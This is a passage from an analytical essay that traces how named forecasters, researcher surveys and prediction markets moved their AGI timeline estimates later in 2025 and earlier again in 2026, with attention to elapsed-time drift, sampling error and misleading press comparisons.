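These records are few because, as FutureSearch notes, most famous people in AI make no specific forecasts or don't update them. The people who do publish updates tend to read and talk to one another, so if five of them move later, that may reflect only one or two independent opinions. Many also round to a whole year, so someone who says "2027" in January and "2028" in February may have moved their forecast by a day or by almost two years.

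### Kokotajlo and Lifland since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both work at the AI Futures Project, which in January 2026 published a history of both forecasters' median dates for AGI, compiled from old posts, comments and survey answers. AGI here means TED-AI, an AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some older entries are for a slightly different milestone. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast, for example, was for a "point of no return".

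| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | — |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | — |
| November 2020 | 2030 | — |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | — | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | — |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | — | 2035 |
| December 2024 | — | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | — |
| February 2025 | 2028 | — |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | — | 2033 |
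| August 2025 | End of 2029 | — |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are inferred from his forecasts of a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The last row is based on a report by Kokotajlo and colleagues that both TED-AI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

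Neither forecaster's recorded median moved later before 2025. Kokotajlo's went from 2030 to 2029 over roughly the same months in 2020–21 while the median on Metaculus's weak-AI question moved later by 15 years. Lifland remembers giving a median of 2041 on that question in 2020, when the crowd's median fell to 2032. If people with views like Lifland's joined the question after the low point, they would have pushed its median later without changing their minds. Two people are too few to settle what happened, but their records fit a change in who was forecasting better than a general loss of confidence.

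Kokotajlo first moved his forecast to a later date in February 2025, the month the Metaculus median for general AI reached its earliest date. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and being able to replace programmers. He suspected that he found it convincing because of "the pretraining slowdown", the diminishing returns to larger training runs that people had been discussing since November. Reports of the slowdown did not measurably lengthen the Metaculus forecast, but they seem to have helped lengthen Kokotajlo's.

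In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt. By November he said "around 2030", because events were running somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland's reasons had less to do with news about AI. In July he pushed his forecast back two years because of corrections to the project's forecasting model and evidence of "downlift" (AI tools slowing programmers down). He pushed it back another two years because of early results from a replacement model. The apparent six-month shift earlier between November 2025 and January 2026 is probably an artefact, because the project plots "2035" as the middle of that year.

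### Allowing for elapsed time

Under the same mid-year convention, Kokotajlo's median moved 41 months later between January 2025 and January 2026, almost exactly as far as the Metaculus median moved from its low point. Because the January 2025 figure is rounded, the true shift could be anywhere from 36 to 47 months.

The January 2025 forecast has no published quartiles, so the drift depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A constant hazard gives 12 months, and a log-normal curve as wide as the February 2025 Metaculus forecast gives about 22. The narrowest plausible curve, taken from Kokotajlo's later forecast for Automated Coder (described below), gives five. This was a real change of view, because at least 19 months of the shift remain after subtracting any of these estimates, and Kokotajlo's stated median doesn't usually vary by a year or two. He gave 2027 every time he was asked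 between December 2022 and January 2025.

Kokotajlo's shift to a later date looks smaller when measured from December 2022, when he expected AGI in about four and a half years. If he had learned nothing afterwards except that AGI hadn't arrived, his median by January 2026 would have moved to August 2030 under a constant hazard, or to the middle of 2029 under the narrow log-normal. His actual median was four months later than the first date and eighteen months later than the second. He kept his date fixed through 2023 and 2024, which means he was growing more optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. In 2025 he lost that added optimism and a little more, much as the Metaculus crowd lost the optimism it had gained after o3.

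### The reversal in 2026, milestone by milestone

In 2026 the AI Futures Project began publishing regular updates that use three milestones. From easiest to hardest, they are Automated Coder, SAR (superhuman AI researcher) and TED-AI.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
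| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | End of 2028 | — |
| SAR | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Comparing forecasts from different rows is misleading. Kokotajlo's SAR forecast moved at least a year earlier in the twelve weeks between August and November, to 2027. His August median for Automated Coder was also in 2027, so comparing it with his November SAR forecast could suggest that nothing had changed.

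The April update reversed a little over 40% of the delay each man had added to his TED-AI forecast. Part of the reason was that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He had also assumed that Automated Coder would need an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years. After using Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced that to one year.

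Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their August forecasts as only slightly shorter, but added a new way of making them. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies:

1. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that they worked twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2.
2. The extra speed, uplift minus one, was doubling every five months.
3. Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of about 20, when the extra speed reached 19.
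4. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested a figure closer to 3.6 months for step 2, but Kokotajlo chose five in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, according to the AI Futures Project. Using 3.6 months in the same calculation gives November 2027, so this deference alone moved the estimate by half a year. Treating the three men's forecasts as independent therefore counts some of the evidence more than once.

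The August update also changed what the project was forecasting. Its dates now assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, because the project's notes implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of the forecasters had been assuming there wouldn't be any. If a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a slowdown long enough to delay Automated Coder for many years, excluding it would move a median that was two years away two or three months earlier, without any new evidence. The August medians moved six to eight months earlier, so the new assumption could account for a good part of the change for anyone who had been allowing for slowdowns, but none of it for anyone who hadn't.

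It can't explain the change in November, because both forecasts made the same assumption. Lifland and his colleagues all expected SAR in 2027 by then, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the fastest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as that report implied.

They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If Kokotajlo's median is near the end of 2027, as the middle of that range suggests, he has undone about 85% of the delay he had added to his forecast date. Measured in years remaining, he has undone all of it, since his median was two and a half years away in January 2025 and is now a little over one year away. Lifland's forecast had moved later by less. Even if he gives only a 35% chance before 2028, a distribution as wide as his August one would put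 his median around the end of 2028 or early 2029, well before the 2031 he gave in April 2025.

Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks for the same reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions to METR's report, including those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought many of the others should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the acceleration. If so, some of the November changes were late, which would fit the experimental finding that people react too little to strong evidence. Because the changes followed the same report, they also look like a shared reaction to one piece of news rather than many forecasters reaching the same view separately.

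### How newspapers made the lengthening look bigger

In early 2026, the press reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, shortly before he moved it earlier again. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and the Washington Post ran similar stories. According to the AI Futures Project, these stories compared mismatched figures.

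The AI 2027 scenario was set around 2027 because Kokotajlo thought that was the single most likely year, but his median at publication was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained this at the time and suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The articles treated 2027 as the old forecast. Most took the new forecast from the project's new model, and the Washington Post also used a median that Kokotajlo had posted on X.

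On a log-normal curve, the wait until the most likely moment is the median wait multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was 4.9 years away. If σ was between 0.6 and 0.85, which covers the spread implied by his April 2025 figures and that of his August 2026 forecast, his most likely date was somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The fair comparisons are therefore:

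- The most likely year moved one to two years later, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029.
- The median moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030.
- Setting the old most likely year against the new median gives three and a half years, and a false impression that Kokotajlo had once been confident of 2027.

The articles also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The model's website displayed results based on Lifland's estimates by default, and Lifland has always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo. His TED-AI median was January 2035. Comparing that date with Kokotajlo's most likely year gives a delay of more than seven years, but neither man had moved his own median by more than about three and a half years since the scenario came out. The project had identified the estimates as Lifland's on the website, but it conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new most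 likely years very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives probabilities for fixed dates as well as medians, so his changes are easier to separate from drift. He forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated. On 20 August 2025, in the post about GPT-5 described earlier, he lowered his probability of this happening by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

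Less than eight months had passed. Under a log-normal fitted to the two starting figures, that much time without automation lowers the 2029 probability by only half a percentage point. Under a constant hazard over the first four years, the drop is 3.5 points. The rest of the ten-point fall came from new information. Greenblatt's median moved only from the start of 2033 to about the end of that year, so someone who followed it alone would have missed a 40% cut in the chance of AGI-like systems within three and a half years.

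Greenblatt gave several reasons for the cut. To automate research by 2029, AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave this a 25% chance, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days and he expected them to double about every 170 days. He thought automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of the work a further three to eighteen months. But he also thought steady progress in 2025 was a reason to trust the trend for longer, which is partly why the 2033 figure fell so little.

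Greenblatt's cut lasted about six months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%, having mostly changed his mind in February. Two generations of programming models had performed better than he expected, and he had got what looked like three to twelve months of useful work from agents built on them, on large software projects with easily checked results. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but now thought they were about twenty times as long.

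The end of 2028 and the start of 2029 are the same deadline, so the three figures of 25%, 15% and 26% can be compared directly. The passage of time alone would have lowered the original 25% to between 18% and 22% by March 2026, so the rise to 26% more than reversed the earlier cut. The post also gives a median of early 2031, but for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing that date with the earlier 2033 would exaggerate how much his timeline shortened. Greenblatt warns that his numbers are unstable and says he moved somewhat later again in the week before publishing.

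The general-AI median on Metaculus also began its first clear fall in February. Newcomers could have caused the crowd's rebound, but at least one experienced forecaster changed his mind in the same weeks and explained why.

### Patel's longer detour

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast. In June 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published his timelines, which had lengthened after he spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small editing jobs for the show. The models were mediocre at these jobs and, unlike a human editor, didn't improve with feedback. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. There was no earlier date to compare with these, so it is unknown how much his timelines lengthened.

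Kokotajlo replied that they disagreed about little except learning on the job, which he gave a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2028. He expected automated programmers to speed up research enough to solve the problem soon afterwards.

On 2 December 2025, Patel was still "moderately bearish in the short term", according to the subtitle of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had both moved their forecasts earlier by the following April, but Patel did not do so until the autumn. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) dates the change to the three months before 13 November. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The new forecast was that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field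 by 2030.

The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from winning competition medals to solving famous open problems in little more than a year. Patel argues that AI research should suit these systems even better, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, which a persistent search through existing ideas can find, whereas mathematicians also want new concepts.

Patel therefore held the longer timeline for at least fourteen months, from June 2025 to August 2026, longer than Greenblatt did. Wiblin recalls that Patel's interviews about what AI still lacked dominated the industry's view in the autumn of 2025. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, influenced Patel in turn by helping with the essay that announced the reversal.

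### Thirteen people on one chart

FutureSearch plotted the medians of thirteen people, along with its own and Metaculus', at four points between 2023 and April 2026 to see how widespread these moves were. Most medians moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026, including the writer, chose an earlier date.

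The later moves in that pattern deserve less weight than the earlier ones. Drift alone could have moved several of these medians later in an uneventful 2025, but no comparable effect moves medians earlier. A period in which every update shortens the forecast therefore requires evidence of faster progress than expected, although the forecasters may all be reacting to the same few models.

The chart's "everyone" also leaves out people who said nothing, and those who see no reason to change their forecast are less likely to publish one. The chart rounds dates, so an update from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. FutureSearch's list of people who moved later doesn't mention Greenblatt, perhaps because his August update hardly changed his median.

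Todd's record is a useful check on the majority. Todd was the only person on the chart whose forecast moved earlier in 2025, and even Todd's predictions from March 2025 underestimated the pace of progress. This is some evidence against dismissing Todd as an enthusiast who got lucky.

Wiblin, who isn't on the chart, reported in July 2026 that his timelines had shortened by about a year since January, and he thought this was typical of the people he reads. His shift was smaller than the 18 months Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved by April, and much smaller than the three-year shift on Metaculus.

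### Besiroglu and Erdil

Everyone discussed so far who moved later in 2025 and has published a forecast since has moved earlier again. Tamay Besiroglu's forecast is the best candidate for a lasting move later. FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shortening of timelines between 2023 and 2025. Because we have Besiroglu's forecasts only from the start and end of that period, we can't date the change more closely or separate it from drift, which could easily amount to two years by itself.

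It is unclear whether Besiroglu has changed forecast since. FutureSearch's comparison ends in April 2026, and FutureSearch doesn't say whether Besiroglu was among those who updated that year. Everyone who did update moved their forecasts to an earlier date, so by then Besiroglu had either kept the same forecast or reversed part of the earlier lengthening.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, founded a company with Besiroglu in 2025, and the two hold related views. On 27 November 2026, after METR's report and after most of the other forecasters had moved their dates earlier, Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about what happens once AI improves itself. Kokotajlo thinks better AI will find ways to use the same chips and data far more efficiently,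 so that each advance speeds up the next and years of progress happen in months. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

Erdil's 2040 forecast is late, but that doesn't mean it moved later. Erdil is also on FutureSearch's chart, which covers only people with at least two published forecasts, and in 2025 publicly forecast the full automation of remote work for around 2045. If that milestone is close enough to full automation to compare, Erdil has since moved about five years earlier, so the 2040 date isn't evidence that Erdil's timeline lengthened. It does show that an informed forecaster could see the evidence of 2026 and still be 13 years from the median date. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those predictions will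 be easier to check than the 2040 one, and if AI falls short of them, Erdil would have reason to choose a later median.

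## Checking against surveys and prediction markets

The named forecasters read and talk to one another, so a more independent check would need a separate group of people who gave an AGI date before, during and after one of the lengthenings. None of the surveys and markets below provides that, mainly because nobody asked the right question at the right times, so they can't test any of the lengthenings. They do confirm the large shortening of 2022 and 2023, and they weakly support the rebound of 2026.

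### AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts has run nearly the same survey of published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It randomly assigns each respondent one of two questions about AGI. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median dates from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) and its later journal version.

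| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving only one year in the previous six years.

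The median forecast for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier over much the same period, so the shift wasn't limited to one website. It went from 2040 on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar, who compared AGI forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, to October 2031 by early 2023.

The surveys offer no similar evidence about the forecasts that moved later. By June 2022, the weak-AI median on Metaculus had risen by 15 years and fallen back, so comparing surveys from 2016 and 2022 would miss both changes. The 2024 survey could provide a starting value for 2025, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* (2025) still described its results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The *FAQ* lists no survey for 2025.

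### The smallest shift a survey can detect

Even a well-timed survey can miss a real change, because a different sample of the same population would give a slightly different median. The spread of the raw 2023 responses, published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), shows how large that error is. Among people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years, but 15% said 7 or fewer and another 15% said 50 or more.

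1. On a logarithmic scale these answers roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.95.
2. The median of n such answers has a standard error of about 1.25 × 0.95 / √n.
3. About 860 people answered this wording, which makes the standard error 0.041, or 4% of the wait. On a 20-year wait, that is ten months.
4. The difference between two surveys of this size has a standard error √2 times as large, or 14 months.
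5. A shift has to be about twice that, 27 months, to stand out from sampling error.

With 230 answers to each survey, the smallest detectable shift is about four and a half years, and with 100 it is six and a half. The 13-year shortening exceeds both limits. The 2025 lengthening on Metaculus might not exceed either, since only about 24 of its 43 months remain after subtracting drift on the three-point log-normal curve.

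That comparison is a little unfair to surveys, because people who think AGI is 20 years away would probably move their date by more months than people who think it is five years away. The expected wait on Metaculus grew by about half between February 2025 and January 2026. If AI researchers' expected wait had grown in the same proportion, from 20 years to 30, even a survey with 100 answers would have shown it.

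The same arithmetic applies to the only expected wait in the table that grew, the wait until every occupation is automated. The forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Six of the 28 years had passed between the surveys, so the wait grew by 22 years, from 120 to 142. Answers to this question also vary more than answers about tasks. If the 2022 survey put it to the same share of respondents as the 2023 survey did, about 200 people answered it. With 200 answers in each survey, a 120-year wait would have to change by roughly 32 years to stand out from noise, which is more than the 22-year increase.

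The calculation is approximate because the published dates come from averaging everyone's probability curves, not from a simple median. Still, the 22-year increase is well within sampling error. The later 49-year fall in the expected wait exceeds sampling error, and Grace and colleagues also found it statistically significant.

Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, also appeared to move later. When asked again about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, researchers gave 15 a later date and only three an earlier one. They had expected most of these tasks fairly soon, so the passing of six or seven years could account for much of the change.

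The AI Impacts surveys are especially prone to this kind of drift because respondents give a number of years, not a calendar date, and people tend to answer in round numbers. If the median respondent always answers "20 years", the median date moves one year later every year, even though nobody has reconsidered the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37, so researchers had become more optimistic.

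### Different questions and different respondents

Question wording changes these forecasts more than most news does. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023 the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, but asking about occupations instead of tasks adds nearly 70 years, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why.

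AI Impacts keeps the mixture of wordings the same in every survey, so the changes between surveys remain meaningful even if the dates don't. That doesn't help readers who compare headlines. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, aggregated them differently, and got a median of 2073. Anyone who compared that with the better-known 2047, which is for tasks alone, would think the forecast had moved 26 years later, though both dates come from the same survey. The mistake would be easy to make, because of the seven articles Adamczewski found that cited the date for tasks or the date for occupations, six gave only the one for tasks.

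Changing the definition makes two surveys of similar researchers hard to compare. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined HLMI for some respondents as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier milestone than the one in the 2016 survey, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. Hadshar lists the 2019 survey's median as 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress by 2019 and given the easier milestone the date they used to give the harder one, or the new wording may not have affected their answers.

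A survey's average forecast can also shift because different people answer. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of the sample rose by ten percentage points, the average date would move about a year earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

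The 2023 survey also invited researchers from six publication venues, up from two. This probably didn't cause the 13-year shortening, because respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. Comparing surveys of different groups can badly mislead, though. Respondents to the survey of 2025 benchmark forecasts described earlier were, according to Epoch AI, mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date given by the published researchers AI Impacts had surveyed a little over a year before.

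When a survey is run can matter more than any of this. Suppose someone had surveyed the Metaculus forecasters once a year and got the published medians. Surveys in February 2025 and February 2026 would have shown the general-AI date moving later by three years. Surveys in August 2025 and July 2026 would have shown it moving earlier by 20 months, with no sign that it had ever moved later.

### The Forecasting Research Institute

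The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments). Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, who worked in teams for four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. One question closely resembled the general-AI question on Metaculus. It kept the two-hour Turing test, the questions across many subjects and the programming problems, but replaced the model car with learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours or less.

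The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, though only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. On the same day, the Metaculus forecast was 2040 for a nearly identical question that included a robotics test, so two groups of practised forecasters differed by 20 years.

The participants weren't wholly independent of Metaculus either. In the written reasons Hadshar quotes, one team pointed out that the site's AGI date had moved 15 years earlier in recent months and suggested that deferring somewhat to the Metaculus community might be wise. Survey respondents who look up the Metaculus median can end up agreeing with it for that reason alone.

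A follow-up survey in the months after the tournament again shows the effect of wording. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, although the smaller group's median date for passing the four tests was 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports AGI dates from a different group, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

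Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date with a 50% chance is later:

1. If G(m) is the probability of AGI by year m, given that it arrives before 2100, the overall probability by then is 0.8 × G(m).
2. Setting this to 50% gives G(m) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.
3. The experts' 50% point was 2050 and their 75% point was 2065, so their 62.5% point is around 2057.

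The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the date when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a particular panellist thinks it has arrived. The institute had earlier corrected its account of a "rapid progress" question because of a similar complication, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Superforecasters' forecasts were 13 years earlier in the 2026 panel than in the 2022 tournament, while experts' forecasts were four years later, or 11 years later after the correction above. These differences don't measure changes of view, because the people and the milestones were different. A system could pass a Turing test and play a video game long before it could outperform good lawyers and accountants at an affordable price.

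A better comparison comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, and its spring 2026 survey. Both times they estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, though they weren't asked for an AGI date twice. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

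The survey respondents moved in the same direction as the Metaculus forecasters in the 2026 rebound, but this is weak evidence because someone can expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI sooner. The timing of the surveys is also a problem. The Metaculus median for general AI was July 2032 in August 2025 and June 2032 in late April 2026, so the two surveys would have missed most of the rise and fall in between even if they had used the Metaculus question.

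Several other surveys of the panel took place during the 2025 lengthening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers 20 November to 20 December. But *Wave 2* was about AI in science, and the later survey was about AI research and development. The institute didn't repeat any question from its first survey until the following spring. Asking the panel for an AGI date each month would have settled whether the lengthening extended beyond Metaculus.

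The panel's dates may already be too late. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The forecasting group Samotsvety has forecast AGI more than once, and comparing forecasts from the same team avoids some of the problem of changing respondents. In January 2023 it gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, defining AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. But its forecasts date from 2022 and January 2023, during the long period when AGI forecasts were moving earlier, so they aren't evidence about any of the moves later.

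### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Prediction markets should be quicker than surveys, since anyone who disagrees with a price can trade on it at once. But most real-money contracts on AGI pay out based on what a company announces, regardless of what its system can do. The US exchange Kalshi lets people bet on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2030. The rules in Solflare's trading-app listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* require only that OpenAI announce it. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a broader contract that pays if any public or private company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI, but not if it only claims "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems.

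The undated listing for the broader contract showed a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029. That is unsurprisingly much higher than most forecasts of AGI itself by then, since a company can make the announcement without building anything new. A change in price could therefore come from news about a company's marketing or contracts as easily as from news about AI.

Prices on contracts with a fixed deadline also fall over time if nothing happens. With a constant yearly hazard h and T years left, the price should be 1 − e^(−hT). PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026), a promotional article, put the Kalshi contract on OpenAI at 42% in early February 2026. With 3.9 years left, that implies a hazard of 14% a year. If traders never changed that estimate and OpenAI made no announcement, the price would fall as follows:

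| Date | Years left | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 3.9 | 42% |
| End of 2026 | 3 | 34% |
| End of 2027 | 2 | 24% |
| End of 2028 | 1 | 13% |

A chart of this price would look like a steady loss of faith in OpenAI, although it shows only elapsed-time drift.

By 3 April 2026 the price should have drifted down to 41%, but Solflare showed 44%. An article by The Information, apparently from late 2025, gave an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. That chance should have fallen to about 8–11% by April, when the contract for an announcement before 2027 stood at 15%. Both comparisons suggest traders became slightly more confident in early 2026, as the Metaculus forecasters did, but the differences are only a few percentage points and the readings come from different websites.

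Prices for several deadlines can be combined into a median date, which avoids the problem of falling prices. In April the OpenAI contracts stood at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply a hazard rate of about 14% a year from 2027 through 2029. If that rate continued, the chance of an announcement would reach 50% around October 2030. A monthly series of such medians starting in February 2025 would be a fair test of whether traders also moved their forecasts later that year, but the scattered prices above start too late for that test.

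### A market with 23 traders

The closest match to a Metaculus question is Manifold's play-money copy of the general-AI question. Archived versions of the Manifold page from 7 April and 15 December 2025 both show 2036.04, with 23 traders. The version from 18 April 2026 shows 2036.38, four months later, still with 23 traders. At face value, Manifold's forecast stayed the same while the Metaculus forecast moved later, then moved slightly later while the Metaculus forecast moved earlier again.

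That shouldn't count as a contradiction, because the copies come from preview addresses, not Manifold's public site, and could repeat old data, as some archived Metaculus pages do. Only the market's trading history would show whether the price really stayed the same.

Manifold's date also seems to be a mean, whereas the Metaculus date is a median. Manifold labels its date "expected" and gives the market an upper limit of 2100, which suggests a mean with later dates counted as 2100. Calculating the same kind of mean for the February 2025 Metaculus forecast, using the three-point log-normal, gives about 2038, even though the median was April 2030. The apparent six-year disagreement between the two sites could therefore come entirely from comparing a mean with a median. For August 2025 the same calculation gives about 2041, so traders who followed Metaculus should have raised Manifold's date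 by about three years.

If the price didn't move, the most likely explanation is that nobody traded. Individual forecasts on Metaculus can also go stale, but newer forecasts there outweigh them.

Traders have little reason to correct a small error in the price of a bet that may take a decade to pay. Even on a real-money contract with a nearer deadline, a trader who paid 42 cents in February 2026 for a contract they thought was worth 46 would expect to earn about 2.4% a year by holding it to the end of 2029, before fees and any interest the exchange paid. With returns that low, prices can stay wrong by several percentage points, which is more than they would move if traders' AGI forecasts shifted a few months later.

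## Whether the reasons for lengthening held up

Forecasters who moved to later dates in 2025 gave four main reasons. Skills that models learned on problems with checkable answers weren't carrying over to messier work. Much of the recent improvement had come from longer thinking time, which companies couldn't keep extending. Models still didn't learn on the job. And the AI Futures Project had found that its AI 2027 model overstated how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. Each reason combined an observation about AI in 2025 with an inference about later years. The observations have mostly held up, but the inferences have held up much less well.

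### Was 2025 a disappointing year?

AI progress in 2025 did not fall short of expectations on most measures, which counts against the simpler explanation that forecasts moved later because progress was disappointing. AI beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, even though forecasters made their predictions around the time of o3's announcement, when optimism was rising fast. The four were FrontierMath, Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, AI scored 72.6% against a forecast of 60%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is the level of human experts, it scored 1.13 against a forecast of 1.1.

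The respondents also badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But the respondents who explained their forecasts mostly expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

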